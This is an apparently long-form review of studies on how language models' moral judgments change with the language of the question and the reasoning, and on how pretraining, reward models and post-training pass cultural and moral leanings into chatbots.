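The first dataset contains 847 conflicts from the Reddit forum where users ask whether they were in the wrong. The community blamed the writer in 53.6% of them. The second contains 1,048 dilemmas from CMoralEval, a Chinese collection, which Li and colleagues rewrote as first-person stories in the same style. Under the original labels, converted to the same format, the writer is at fault in 50% of them. DeepSeek-R1 translated the Reddit posts into Chinese, and Qwen3-235B translated the Chinese dilemmas into English.

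The researchers set the reasoning language by changing one instruction. The Chinese version began, "You are a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese." Nine of the 13 models completed all four combinations of question language and reasoning language. The other four completed only the all-English and all-Chinese combinations, because Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini did not reason in Chinese when told to, and Kimi K2 and Llama 4 Maverick do not produce separate reasoning.

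Let Y(input, reasoning) be the percentage of dilemmas in which the model blames the writer. Each effect is the average of two differences:

input effect = ½ × ( |Y(Chinese, English) − Y(English, English)| + |Y(Chinese, Chinese) − Y(English, Chinese)| )

reasoning effect = ½ × ( |Y(English, Chinese) − Y(English, English)| + |Y(Chinese, Chinese) − Y(Chinese, English)| )

The vertical bars mean that only the size of a difference counts, not its direction. The table shows the calculation for two models on the Reddit conflicts. Each combination lists the input language first.

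| Model | English, English | English, Chinese | Chinese, English | Chinese, Chinese | Input effect | Reasoning effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ernie 4.5 | 54.9% | 33.7% | 57.4% | 30.9% | 2.7 points | 23.9 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42.7% | 40.0% | 43.4% | 44.8% | 2.8 points | 2.1 points |

Ernie blamed the writer about as often when the dilemma was translated, but far less often when told to reason in Chinese. Neither change had much effect on how often Claude blamed the writer.

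Li and colleagues report an average reasoning effect across the nine models of 7.2 percentage points on the Reddit conflicts and 6.9 on the Chinese dilemmas. The input effects are about half as large, at 3.5 and 3.3 points.

These averages do not match the percentages that the paper prints for each model. Applying the formulas to the printed percentages gives a reasoning effect of 11.3 points and an input effect of 7.2 points on the Reddit conflicts, and 6.2 and 2.0 points on the Chinese dilemmas. Some of the printed percentages must be wrong, because a percentage can't change by more than the share of verdicts that change. Grok's percentage on the Reddit conflicts changes by 19 points when only the reasoning language changes, yet the paper also reports that this changed only 12% of Grok's verdicts. Reasoning language has the larger average effect in both sets of figures, but how much larger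 is uncertain.

### More lenient on average, but changing both ways

The claim that reasoning language matters twice as much as input language applies to the overall percentage of writers blamed, but not to the share of individual verdicts that changed. On average, switching the input language changed 18% of verdicts on the Reddit conflicts and 16% on the Chinese dilemmas, while switching the reasoning language changed 18% and 13%.

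The effects of reasoning language and input language differ mainly in direction. Across 13,017 pairs of answers that differed only in reasoning language, 19% of the verdicts changed. Of those changes, 68% cleared a writer in Chinese whom the model had blamed in English, and 32% went the other way, so reasoning in Chinese produced a net shift of about 7 percentage points towards leniency. Changes caused by the input language had no consistent direction across models, so they largely cancelled out in the overall percentage.

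The language of the question therefore matters as much as the language of the reasoning for someone asking about a particular dispute. An auditor who compared only overall percentages would miss most of the changed verdicts.

### Models do not sort by country

Li and colleagues used the changed verdicts to sort the nine models into four classes. The flip rate in the table is the share of verdicts that changed when both the input and the reasoning were in Chinese rather than English, taken from the dataset where that share was higher. The ratio is the number of verdicts that changed with the reasoning language divided by the number that changed with the input language.

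| Model | Developer's country | Access | Flip rate | Ratio, Reddit | Ratio, Chinese dilemmas | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ernie 4.5 21B | China | Open-weight | 36.5% | 1.15 | 1.08 | Unstable |
| Qwen3 235B | China | Open-weight | 23.4% | 0.92 | 1.00 | Unstable |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | United States | Open-weight | 22.6% | 1.01 | 0.93 | Unstable |
| Magistral Medium | France | Proprietary | 22.5% | 1.04 | 0.83 | Unstable |
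| GPT-OSS 20B | United States | Open-weight | 21.0% | 0.83 | 0.58 | Volatile |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | United States | Proprietary | 19.0% | 1.00 | 0.59 | Context-sensitive |
| DeepSeek R1 | China | Open-weight | 17.4% | 1.13 | 0.86 | Coherent |
| Grok 4 | United States | Proprietary | 16.9% | 0.82 | 0.56 | Context-sensitive |
| GLM-4.6 | China | Open-weight | 16.2% | 0.84 | 0.73 | Context-sensitive |

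A model is unstable if its flip rate is high but its ratio stays in the same range on both datasets. It is context-sensitive if its flip rate is low but its ratio falls below 0.8 on the Chinese dilemmas, which means that input language changed clearly more verdicts there. A model with both a high flip rate and this drop in the ratio is volatile, and a model with neither is coherent.

Chinese and American models appear in both the unstable class (two Chinese, one American and one French) and the context-sensitive class (two American and one Chinese). Chinese models have both the highest and the lowest flip rates. They average 23% and the American models 20%, but the Chinese average falls to 19% without Ernie. The classes do not separate open-weight from proprietary models either, since two of them contain both.

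The class boundaries are less reliable than the flip rates. Li and colleagues set the threshold for a high flip rate at the median of their own sample, 21%, and GPT-OSS falls exactly on it. Grok's ratio on the Reddit conflicts is 0.82, so a few more changed verdicts would have put it below 0.8 on both datasets and classified it as coherent. Li and colleagues call the thresholds illustrative and say other users should adjust them.

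### Stable priorities and a changing threshold

A model that blames fewer people in Chinese might be weighing different considerations, or weighing the same ones and requiring a stronger case before it blames anyone. To find out which, five language models scored each dilemma from −2 to +2 on the six moral foundations, according to how far the writer's own account was guided by each. Li and colleagues then fitted an equation that predicts a model's verdicts from those scores:

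log[P / (1 − P)] = b₀ + b₁ × care + b₂ × equality + …

P is the probability that the model blames the writer, and b₀ is its strictness before any foundation is taken into account. The other coefficients show how much each foundation makes blame more or less likely. The researchers split authority into family and social authority because the Reddit conflicts are mostly about families and the Chinese dilemmas are mostly about institutions.

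The coefficients kept nearly the same order in both languages, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. However, Ernie's intercept (b₀) on the Reddit conflicts fell from 0.22 when the question and reasoning were both in English to −0.94 when both were in Chinese. For a dilemma that scores zero on every foundation, that lowers the predicted chance of blame from 55% to 28%. Li and colleagues call this pattern calibration drift rather than value drift, and suggest that developers could correct it more easily than a change in values.

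The equation shows that similar features of a dilemma predict blame in both languages, but it doesn't describe the model's explanations, and a model could still give quite different reasons for a particular verdict. In one case, the administrator of an online forum deleted every thread about a controversial public figure. Reasoning in English, a model called this censorship and blamed the administrator. Reasoning in Chinese, it cleared the administrator and noted that China emphasises keeping cyberspace clean. The researchers chose such cases because the shift was large, so these cases don't show how often the reasons change.

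### What else changes with the language

The instructions for translating the Reddit posts let DeepSeek adapt them to Chinese culture. In one story, YouTube became the Chinese app Xiaohongshu, and a text message became a WeChat link. A model could reasonably conclude that the Chinese version took place in China, so the setting may have changed along with the language. Li and colleagues repeated the Reddit experiment with Google Translate in the eight models available and found a reasoning effect of 7.8 points and an input effect of 3.4. The reasoning effect was therefore larger than the input effect even without DeepSeek's translations.

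The Chinese reasoning also had only about a quarter as many characters as the English. A Chinese character carries more meaning than a letter, which explains part of the gap. But lenient verdicts tended to come with shorter reasoning, so a model might be more lenient in Chinese partly because it reasons less. Comparing answers of similar length would help separate the effect of language from that of reasoning length.

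The instruction sets the reasoning language and also tells the model to be a native speaker. Ernie's results suggest that the native-speaker part matters. On the Chinese dilemmas presented in Chinese, Ernie never reasoned in English when told to, yet it blamed the writer in 44% of cases under that instruction and in 32% when told to reason in Chinese. The language of its reasoning cannot explain that gap. Among the six models that followed the instruction at least 90% of the time, the effect of the reasoning language was 5.2 points and that of the input language was 3.5, a ratio of about 1.5.

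In a small follow-up with 30 stories, three models were told to answer in Chinese but use the same moral standards as in English. Ernie's flip rate fell from 50% to 37%, Qwen's from 29% to 25% and Claude's from 12% to 8%. Imitating how a Chinese speaker would be expected to judge may therefore explain part of the shift, but apparently not most of it.

Since the study covers only English and Chinese, it can't show whether Chinese itself makes models lenient or whether Arabic or Hindi would do the same. Each model also answered only once per condition, and nobody measured how many verdicts would change if the English story were reworded in English. Oh and Demberg changed a fifth of Llama 3.1 70B's answers just by relabelling the options, a rate close to most of the flip rates in the table. Some of those changes may come from borderline dilemmas, where any new wording could change the verdict.

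### Different verdicts, similar stated frameworks

*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested more languages but did not separate the language of the input from the language of the reasoning. The study gave 13 models questions in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish about whether actions were permissible. The models are all open-weight, have 2 to 70 billion parameters, and come from the Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families.

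UniMoral is the most useful of the four datasets because native speakers of each language supplied its judgments. The models' agreement with those judgments, measured by F1 score (0 to 1), was 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. If models adopted the norms of whichever language they were using, they should agree with Hindi speakers in Hindi about as well as with English speakers in English. On dilemmas that Chinese annotators labelled, the models did best in Russian (0.51), and their English answers matched the labels slightly better than their Chinese ones.

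Agreement in Hindi could be low because the models understand Hindi poorly, or because the labels are noisier if the Hindi speakers disagreed more among themselves. Researchers could help tell which by translating the Hindi dilemmas into English and comparing the models' answers with the same Hindi speakers' judgments. If agreement rose, the models' weakness in Hindi would be the likely cause.

Farid and colleagues then used Llama 3.3 70B to score the explanations for ten ethical frameworks. Utilitarianism received the most weight, between 38% and 56%, in every language except Hindi, where deontology led with 38%. The researchers conclude that language changes a model's judgments more than it changes the moral ideas behind them. Li and colleagues found similarly stable priorities by a different method.

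The evidence on frameworks is narrower than the evidence on verdicts because it comes from a single model, Qwen3.5-27B, and one expert checked only 40 explanations, half in English and half in Hindi. A label as broad as utilitarianism can also cover explanations that disagree about which consequences count, such as whether to include harm to a family's reputation.

Farid and colleagues' cultural interpretation is also inconsistent. They treat the Hindi preference for duty as broadly consistent with South Asian norms, but treat utilitarianism in Arabic, Chinese and Russian as a Western pattern that has spread. Their regression gives little support for stable local values. In the translated datasets, models were more likely to answer "permissible" when a dilemma contained more words about care in four of the six languages. But when Farid and colleagues used native speakers' moral values to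 predict the models' decisions on UniMoral, care had no significant effect in any language.

### Do differences follow institutions?

*Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* tests a more precise explanation than culture. Where tax revenue disappears and officials expect bribes, people may judge tax evasion or an informal payment less harshly. If their writing reflects this, a model might learn the same attitude along with the language. The differences between its judgments in different languages should then be largest for dilemmas about institutions, and for countries whose institutions differ most.

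Both of the paper's studies were preregistered. Six models rated how acceptable various actions were, from 1 to 5, in nine languages, including Danish and Bengali. The first study used dilemmas that named the institution openly, such as one about an informal payment to an official for a permit. Across 48,128 ratings, the differences between languages were no larger on these dilemmas than on personal ones, such as deceiving a friend (p = 0.59). The differences between pairs of languages also did not correlate significantly with the differences between their countries' scores for corruption, rule of law and press freedom (r = 0.38, p = 0.10).

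One possible reason for the null result is that safety training makes a model give a standard answer whenever a prompt contains a word like "bribe". The second study therefore added ambiguous versions, which kept the situation but left out the explicit statement that an institution had failed. The main prediction was that differences between languages would be larger on the ambiguous versions than on the explicit ones, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.086). The differences were significantly larger on the ambiguous versions than on the personal dilemmas (p = 0.007).

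The link to institutions is weaker still. With all nine languages, the correlation for ambiguous dilemmas was 0.16 (p = 0.21). Removing Chinese, which was not in the original plan, raised it to 0.52 (p = 0.033). The paper offers reasons why Chinese might be an exception, including content moderation, and calls this result exploratory. The result is weak evidence because any of the nine languages could have turned out to be the exception and been removed. For explicit dilemmas, the correlation was 0.38 in the first study and −0.28 in the second, which shows how unstable these figures are with so few languages.

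The differences between languages were also small. The average rating of an ambiguous dilemma typically varied by less than a third of a point on the five-point scale, and hardly at all when the dilemma was about favouring relatives. Hindi answers were consistently the most permissive, although Bengali answers had the lowest institutional score.

### Adapting dilemmas instead of translating them

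A literal translation can leave foreign details in a dilemma. A story about Thanksgiving translated literally into Korean still takes place in an American family, so the model may apply American norms to it. In *MET*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) built the MCLASH benchmark to avoid this. They started with 345 long English dilemmas, had Qwen3-32B adapt them for speakers of Chinese, Hindi, Korean, Malay and Spanish, and asked native speakers to correct the results. In a Korean version, Amazon might become Naver or Kakao. The researchers dropped situations that made no sense in a culture, which left 1,852 across the six languages.

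Adapting the dilemmas makes them more realistic but makes the languages harder to compare. If a model condemns Amazon in English and excuses Naver in Korean, the difference could come from the language, the company or the setting. An experiment like Li and colleagues' needs the same story in both languages, while a test of whether a model gives sensible advice in Korea needs a Korean story.

In each MCLASH situation, the model reads descriptions of characters with particular values and must say whether an action is acceptable from a character's point of view. The correct answer (yes, no or ambiguous) follows from the description, so MCLASH doesn't directly test agreement with local norms either. A model can score well in Malay by understanding the character, without knowing what most Malay speakers would think.

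Lee and colleagues also tried to improve the answers. In their prompting method, MET, a model first picks relevant ideas from a list of 37, such as deontology or stakeholder interests, and then reasons with them in the user's language. Their training method, MET-D, has the model work through 500 artificial scenarios per language, each involving five characters, and then trains it on its own reasoning from the cases where it reached the right answer. This doesn't require reasoning from a stronger model, although Qwen3-32B wrote the scenarios.

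| Model | MCLASH score without the method | With MET prompting | With MET-D training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 58.8 | 58.8 | 62.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.7 | 61.3 | 64.0 |
| Gemma3-4B | 61.0 | 57.1 | 64.8 |

Prompting alone did little for the Qwen models and made Gemma worse. Training raised all three scores by 3 to 4 points. It also made Qwen3-4B reason in the user's language 62 percentage points more often, which helps users check the reasoning.

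The artificial scenarios have the same structure as MCLASH, so practice with the format may explain some of the gain. But the three models also improved by an average of 4.2 points on a translated set of short dilemmas with a different structure, which suggests that they learned something more general. It is less clear whether they became more sensitive to culture. The paper treats selecting contractarianism in Korean as a sign of Confucian values, but contractarianism, the idea that moral rules rest on an agreement, comes mainly from European philosophy.

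### Error or fitting adaptation

Some moral questions depend on local expectations. In another Reddit conflict, a woman asks her sister and brother-in-law, who are staying with her after losing their home, to stop showering together. When the question and the reasoning were both in English, a model's answer was that she was at fault for needlessly restricting guests under great stress. When both were in Chinese, its answer was that hosts may set basic rules and that shared bathing can be awkward in a Chinese family. If the family were Chinese, the second answer might be better advice. A model that gave the same answers everywhere would have to apply one community's manners to everyone.

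Li and colleagues point out that bilingual people also judge some dilemmas differently in a foreign language, so a shift between languages isn't necessarily a defect specific to machines. This doesn't show that the shift is justified, though. Someone who becomes more lenient in a second language is still the same person facing the same facts, and could reasonably regard the change as a bias.

The case for calling the shifts errors is strongest when only the reasoning language changes. The model then receives the same story, word for word, with the same information about the people in it. A user has no reason to expect a different verdict because the model reasoned in another language, and in many products the user would never see the reasoning.

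The direction of the shifts also counts against adaptation. If models adapted to Chinese norms, their answers should be closer to Chinese people's judgments when they work in Chinese than when they work in English, but they were further away. The writer is at fault in 50% of the Chinese dilemmas according to the original labels. On average, the 13 models blamed the writer in about 33% when they worked in English and 29% when they worked in Chinese. The comparison is rough, because the 50% comes from converting multiple-choice answers, and a model could match that percentage without agreeing on each dilemma. But it fits the low agreement that Farid and colleagues found with speakers of Hindi and Arabic.

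The language of a question is also weak evidence of where the person asking lives. Jin and colleagues note that their translations could not distinguish the Spanish of Spain from that of Mexico, and a model often can't tell them apart in a question either. A Chinese student in Canada may ask in Chinese about a Canadian landlord. When the answer depends on local custom, the model could ask where the people involved live instead of inferring it from the language.

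Li and colleagues leave open whether developers should aim for consistency or adaptation, but argue that users should at least know when a model answers differently. Researchers could distinguish adaptation from noise by comparing dilemmas on which two communities disagree, such as household rules, with dilemmas on which they agree, such as whether to hide a fatal defect in a product. A model that adapts well would move towards local opinion on the first kind and keep its verdict on the second. If its verdicts changed equally often on both, the language would be adding noise.

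## What pretraining and post-training each contribute

Haslett and colleagues found that all 20 of their Chinese and American models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people, but they could only speculate about the cause. When an open-weight model has a published base version, researchers can look for the cause by tracing a moral leaning back to the training stage where it first appears.

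### Three stages of training

Pretraining alone can give a model a cultural leaning. If most weddings in its training text are American, the model will tend to continue a wedding story in an American way. Post-training usually adds instruction tuning, in which the model learns from questions paired with good answers, and preference learning, in which it learns from comparisons where a person or another model has picked the better of two answers.

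People can't judge every answer a model writes during training, so many developers train a *reward model* to do it for them. It takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. It usually starts as a copy of a language model, with a new final step that produces a score instead of the next word. The developer then trains it to give higher scores to the answers people preferred, using the Bradley–Terry formula, which Kilov and colleagues also used to rank answers.

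The chatbot then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the chatbot from drifting too far from its starting point. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the result that this process approximates:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β sets how much the reward counts. Suppose β is 1 and a model is four times as likely to advise keeping a promise as breaking it. The reward model would have to score breaking the promise about 1.4 points higher to make the two answers equally likely (e^1.4 ≈ 4). A leaning from pretraining can therefore reach the finished chatbot through the old probabilities and through the reward model, which also began as a pretrained model.

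Each stage calls for different evidence.

| Stage | What the model learns from | Evidence that a leaning entered there |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, books and other text | The base model already has the leaning, and differences between base models survive identical tuning |
| Instruction tuning | Example answers | The base model lacks the leaning, and different example answers produce a different leaning |
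| Preference learning | Choices between answers | The model lacks the leaning after instruction tuning, and different comparisons or a different reward model change it |

The weakness in comparing base and tuned models is that the base model may answer questions unreliably. If it picks options almost at random, it will seem to have no leaning, and any tuning that teaches it to answer properly will seem to have created one.

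### Freedom, love and the choice of base model

Christian and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using very simple questions. They tested ten leading open-weight reward models, six built on Meta's Llama 3 and four on Google's Gemma 2. The 54 prompts asked for the best or worst thing in one word, for example "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model scored a list of words as possible answers.

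The words came from a dictionary that psychologists use to measure concern with *agency* and *communion*. Agency covers individual goals, with words such as freedom, success and ability, while communion covers relationships, with words such as love, family and friendship. The researchers ranked the words by score and compared the two groups' median ranks.

When the prompt asked for the best thing, the Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based ones did. Both differences reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing, as they should if the scores reflect values. The differences were medium-sized, at about 0.4 standard deviations. Both groups still had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring answers, with on average 3.7 communion and 2.3 agency words for the Llama-based models, and 5 communion and 0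 agency words for the Gemma-based ones.

The results for moral foundations are less clear. On the positive prompts, the Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and the Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference on care reversed when the prompts asked for the worst thing. The differences on authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction. A reward model that scores "obedience" highly as both the best thing and the worst thing may simply give that word high scores whatever the prompt.

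The preference data can't explain the main result, because in an earlier test, two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data still differed. The one built on Gemma gave its top scores to versions of "Love", while the one built on Llama gave them to "Freedom". Christian and colleagues therefore measured the probability that the underlying language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, gave to agency and communion nouns. They found the same split in both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained versions.

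To see whether this was one of many small differences between the two families, they then compared the probabilities of every word or word piece that both models use:

score = ½ × (p + q) × (log q − log p)

Here p is Gemma's probability for the word and q is Llama's. If Gemma answers "Freedom" 5% of the time and Llama 40%, the score is ½ × 0.45 × 2.08, or about 0.47. The first part of the formula keeps rare words from dominating. A word with a probability of one in a million in one model and one in ten thousand in the other scores only about 0.0002, although the ratio between the two probabilities is larger than for "Freedom". As a check, the researchers retrained a Gemma model to answer with ten words such as "duty" and "obedience", and the formula ranked those ten words highest.

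Among more than 85,000 words and word pieces, "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" the second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models. The gap mostly grew with model size, so larger models are not converging on a common answer to this question.

### How much preference data it takes

Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models from different base models, using identical data and settings. The gap between the Llama and Gemma versions was widest at the start. With about 77,000 preference pairs, it narrowed for roughly the first third of training, then stopped narrowing.

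| Base models | Preference pairs | Gap in agency and communion at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 13,000 to 77,000 | Still present |
| Llama and Gemma | About 106,000 | Largely countered |
| Qwen, compared with Llama or Gemma | About 106,000 | Still present |
| Llama and Gemma, trained by another team | More than 630,000 | Still large |

The last row comes from a different training method, which is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text and may preserve its leanings too. The Qwen row is harder to explain, because Qwen favoured communion even more than Gemma did and its gap didn't shrink during training. According to Christian and colleagues, a separate 2026 study by Murthy and colleagues also found that differences between base models narrowed during preference learning without disappearing.

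Qwen, a Chinese model, leans strongly toward communion. Gemma, an American model, leans the same way relative to Llama, and on this measure it is closer to Qwen than to Llama, which is also American. Qwen's leaning is therefore not clear evidence of Chinese collectivism.

The experiment's reward models started from instruction-tuned models, so the training runs alone can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of instruction tuning. The case for pretraining's influence depends on the word probabilities in the pretrained versions of those models. Also, a preference for "Freedom" over "Love" as a one-word answer may not predict what a chatbot advises someone who has to choose between a career and a sick parent.

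### What the base models already distinguish

A model can also distinguish moral concerns without favouring any of them. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* tested this in seven pairs of base and instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The researchers fed each model about 200 short scenarios for each of five moral foundations and recorded its activations. For a foundation such as care, they subtracted the average activations for other scenarios from the average for care scenarios to get a direction representing care in the model's internal space. They then fed the model Reddit posts that people had labelled and measured how far each post lay along that direction.

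In all seven base models, posts about each of the five moral foundations were distinguishable from other posts. Authority was usually the clearest and loyalty the least clear. The Chinese model Qwen2.5-7B had the sharpest distinctions overall. So a model can acquire these categories just by learning to predict text, without human raters or example answers.

However, some of the 35 distinctions are faint. The paper's minimum standard is an AUC of 0.55. At that level, a post about care would lie further along the care direction than a post not about care only 55% of the time, against 50% by chance. The result is also weak evidence about a model's priorities, because a base model may represent authority clearly but give it no weight in a verdict.

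*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on default assumptions. Its benchmark, CultureLens, contains 9,261 everyday situations based on published descriptions of customs in 75 countries. In one, a guest hands the host of a birthday party a wrapped present. In Indonesia, the host would usually put it aside and open it later. Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3.5-27B wrote advice for each situation, and two other language models judged whether the advice fitted the documented custom.

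When the question didn't name a country, the models' advice fitted customs in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States more often than customs elsewhere. The gap was between 22 and 26 percentage points in all three models, including the Chinese one. Naming the country reduced it to between 7 and 9 points. Adding "United States" to a question changed the models' activations less than adding any other country, which is consistent with an American setting being their default.

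All the questions were in English, so the assumption may be a sensible guess. Someone who asks in English what to do with a birthday present is more likely to live in the United States than in Indonesia. Asking the same questions in Chinese or Indonesian would show whether the default changes with the language or stays American. The models had already been through both pretraining and post-training, so the results don't show which stage produced the default.

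A training experiment by Arif and colleagues suggests that post-training can more easily teach a model to correct false claims about a country's customs than improve its advice when the prompt names only the country. When a prompt contained a false claim, Llama's advice fitted the real custom 17% of the time. After training on a few thousand examples that corrected such claims, the figure rose to 85%, and it was just as high for eight countries that weren't in the training data. When the prompt named only the country, the same training raised the figure from 59% to 70%.

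### A habit that appears with chat training

Other leanings seem to be absent from the base model. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several models with people. In its first study, the models and a representative sample of 285 Americans answered 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than the people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. When good consequences conflicted with a moral rule, the models usually endorsed doing nothing, and did so more often than people. Psychologists call this preference for inaction *omission bias*.

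Moral dilemmas are usually worded so that answering "no" means doing nothing. The second study, with 474 people, reworded the questions to separate the two. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives an example in which a roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call. The question is either "Do you leave the call to help?" or "Do you stay on the call rather than help?", and answering "no" to both gives contradictory advice.

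The two biases can occur together, and reversing the question can measure each. Suppose a model answers "no" to leaving the call in 80% of cases and "no" to staying in 60%. It then chooses to help 20% of the time under the first wording and 60% under the second, an average of 40%. Its omission bias is 10 points, because 40% is 10 points below an even split. Its bias towards the word "no" is 20 points, because it answers "no" 70% of the time on average, 20 points above an even split.

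Most of the models leaned towards "no", unlike people. Both biases appeared again in a third study, with 491 people and everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that a fourth study looked for the source by comparing the pretrained version of Llama 3.1, the version tuned for chat, and Centaur, a Llama model that researchers had retrained on people's choices in psychology experiments. Only the chat version had both biases. Centaur is a useful control because it shows that retraining a model doesn't automatically produce the biases.

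Cheung and colleagues conclude that the biases likely arise from tuning models for use as chatbots. This is the clearest case of a moral leaning that enters after pretraining, but the evidence comes from one family of models. OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the base versions of GPT-4o or Claude, so outside researchers can't repeat the comparison on them. Because the comparison treats chat tuning as a single step, it also can't show whether training on example answers or preference learning produced the biases.

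Not every tuned model is biased toward answering "no". In Wu and Deng's stories, DeepSeek-R1 accepted more than half of the forbidden actions, and accepting always meant answering "yes". The pretrained Llama may have shown neither bias simply because it answered partly at random. Oh and Demberg showed how much the labels on the options can affect even tuned Llama models. A convincing comparison would first check that the base model gets obvious cases right, such as whether to save a life when doing so has no downside.

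### Tuning that moves models in different directions

Two studies of several model families suggest that post-training doesn't push every model towards the same values, which weakens a natural explanation for why models from different countries answer alike.

Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, wrote situations in which a local custom conflicts with someone's personal preference, and the model has to choose between following the custom and allowing the preference. For instance, a guest at a dinner in India can wait for the host to begin or start eating while the food is hot. The researchers compared answers before and after tuning for the open-weight models that had a base version. *Tracing Moral Foundations* made a similar comparison using activations, measuring whether each model separated the five moral foundations more or less clearly after post-training, and by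 how much.

| Model family | Developer's country | Custom or preference, after tuning | Separation of moral foundations, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | United States | Largest move towards preference | Care much clearer (+0.35) |
| Mistral 7B | France | Largest move towards custom | Sanctity clearer (+0.25) |
| Qwen | China | Slight move towards preference (Qwen3-4B) | All five less clear (Qwen2.5-7B, −0.09 to −0.34) |
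| DeepSeek 7B | China | Move towards custom | Not tested |

In Borah and colleagues' results, tuning moved one Chinese and one Western model towards following custom and one of each away from it, so the developer's country doesn't predict the direction of the change. Qwen and Mistral both ended up mostly following custom, although tuning had moved Qwen away from it and Mistral towards it. A study of the finished models alone would have missed this difference.

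Neither direction is an improvement in itself. When Borah and colleagues asked 200 people in five countries about similar situations, participants agreed least with one another about situations set in their own country.

In the activation results, post-training weakened the distinctions in Qwen2.5-7B and strengthened some of them in Llama and Mistral. This is limited evidence of a national pattern, because all the Chinese models in that study come from Alibaba and the larger Llama model hardly changed. The method also slightly favours base models, because the researchers measured each pair of base and tuned models at the layer where the base version separated a foundation best. A tuned model that separates it better at another layer would appear to have become worse at separating it.

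A second result is less open to that objection. When the researchers added the direction for a moral foundation to a model's activations, its answers to the Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2 shifted towards that foundation. After tuning, this shift was two to four times smaller in the Qwen models, more than three times larger in Llama 3.1 8B, and also larger in Mistral. Tuning had changed how strongly the categories from pretraining affect what a model says, and the change differed between model families.

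The two studies' findings are consistent for the two models they share, Llama and Mistral. Moral Foundations Theory links care to the protection of individuals and sanctity to the cohesion of groups. Tuning made care clearer in Llama, which also moved towards personal preference, and sanctity clearer in Mistral, which moved towards custom. With only two models, this consistency could easily be a coincidence.

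### What a lopsided mixture does

Neither study could examine the companies' tuning data, so neither can explain why Llama and Mistral diverged. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, created the tuning data themselves. They started with American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans or people who differ in education or religion, have different majority answers. For each pair, they made 11 training sets, in which the share of answers reflecting the first group's opinion rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. They then trained the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-2-7B on these sets.

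The measure of the outcome is simple:

agreement = matches with group 1 / (matches with group 1 + matches with group 2)

If a model gives the Democratic majority's answer to 120 questions, the Republican majority's to 60 and some other answer to 20, its agreement is 120/180, or 0.67, excluding the 20 other answers. If 60% of its training answers were Democratic, training has amplified the imbalance by 0.07.

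Every model started with instruction tuning. Some then went through *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which makes a preferred answer more likely than a rejected one without a separate reward model. Others went through *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), in which the model generates several answers to a question and training favours those with above-average rewards. Two other sequences used both methods, one starting with DPO and the other with GRPO.

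All five training sequences amplified the imbalance on reworded versions of training questions. On new questions, the models shifted in the same direction, but less. Sequences that ended with GRPO amplified the imbalance least. The choice of sequence mattered more than the choice of base model. When the models reasoned before answering, their agreement stayed close to the mixture in the training data.

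Amplification could help explain why GPT-4 gave much more weight than people did to the number of lives in the self-driving-car dilemmas. A moderate majority among the example answers or raters might produce a stronger preference in the model. But Liu, Xu and colleagues tested survey opinions, not these dilemmas, and the mix of example answers and raters OpenAI used is not publicly known.

They also gave 11 copies of Llama different political leanings, with Democratic agreement ranging from 0.00 to 0.99, and then tried to undo those leanings by training the copies on new data mixtures. A second round of instruction tuning with roughly balanced data brought every copy back to the middle. DPO with balanced data changed their leanings little, and restoring balance in the most partisan copies required a clear majority of opposing answers. For some copies, no mixture restored balance when the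 training sequence included GRPO.

Christian and colleagues found that leanings from the base model survived training on 100,000 comparisons, whereas Liu, Xu and colleagues used tuning data to move a model from one end of a scale to the other. The results probably differ because of what the data covered. General preference data consist largely of comparisons between answers to everyday requests, few of which bear on whether freedom matters more than love. Liu, Xu and colleagues trained directly on the questions they were measuring.

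The same distinction may explain why national differences appear on some topics and not on others. A company can determine its model's answer on surrogacy by writing tuning examples about it. On topics the tuning data never mention, the model may rely on what it learned in pretraining.

### Why Chinese and American models answer alike

Haslett and colleagues suggest two kinds of explanation: shared training text, much of it in English, and similar tuning, including training on other models' outputs.

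The best evidence that shared text matters is that base models already differ in their values and general preference data only partly remove those differences, so pretraining can have a lasting effect. Heavy training on English text would produce the Anglophone default that Llama, Gemma and Qwen share. But Christian and colleagues' results also complicate this explanation. Llama and Gemma are both American and presumably learned mostly from English text, yet they differ sharply on "Freedom" and "Love". English text doesn't contain a single set of values, though it could still produce a common leaning on questions where most of its writers agree, such as whether divorce is acceptable.

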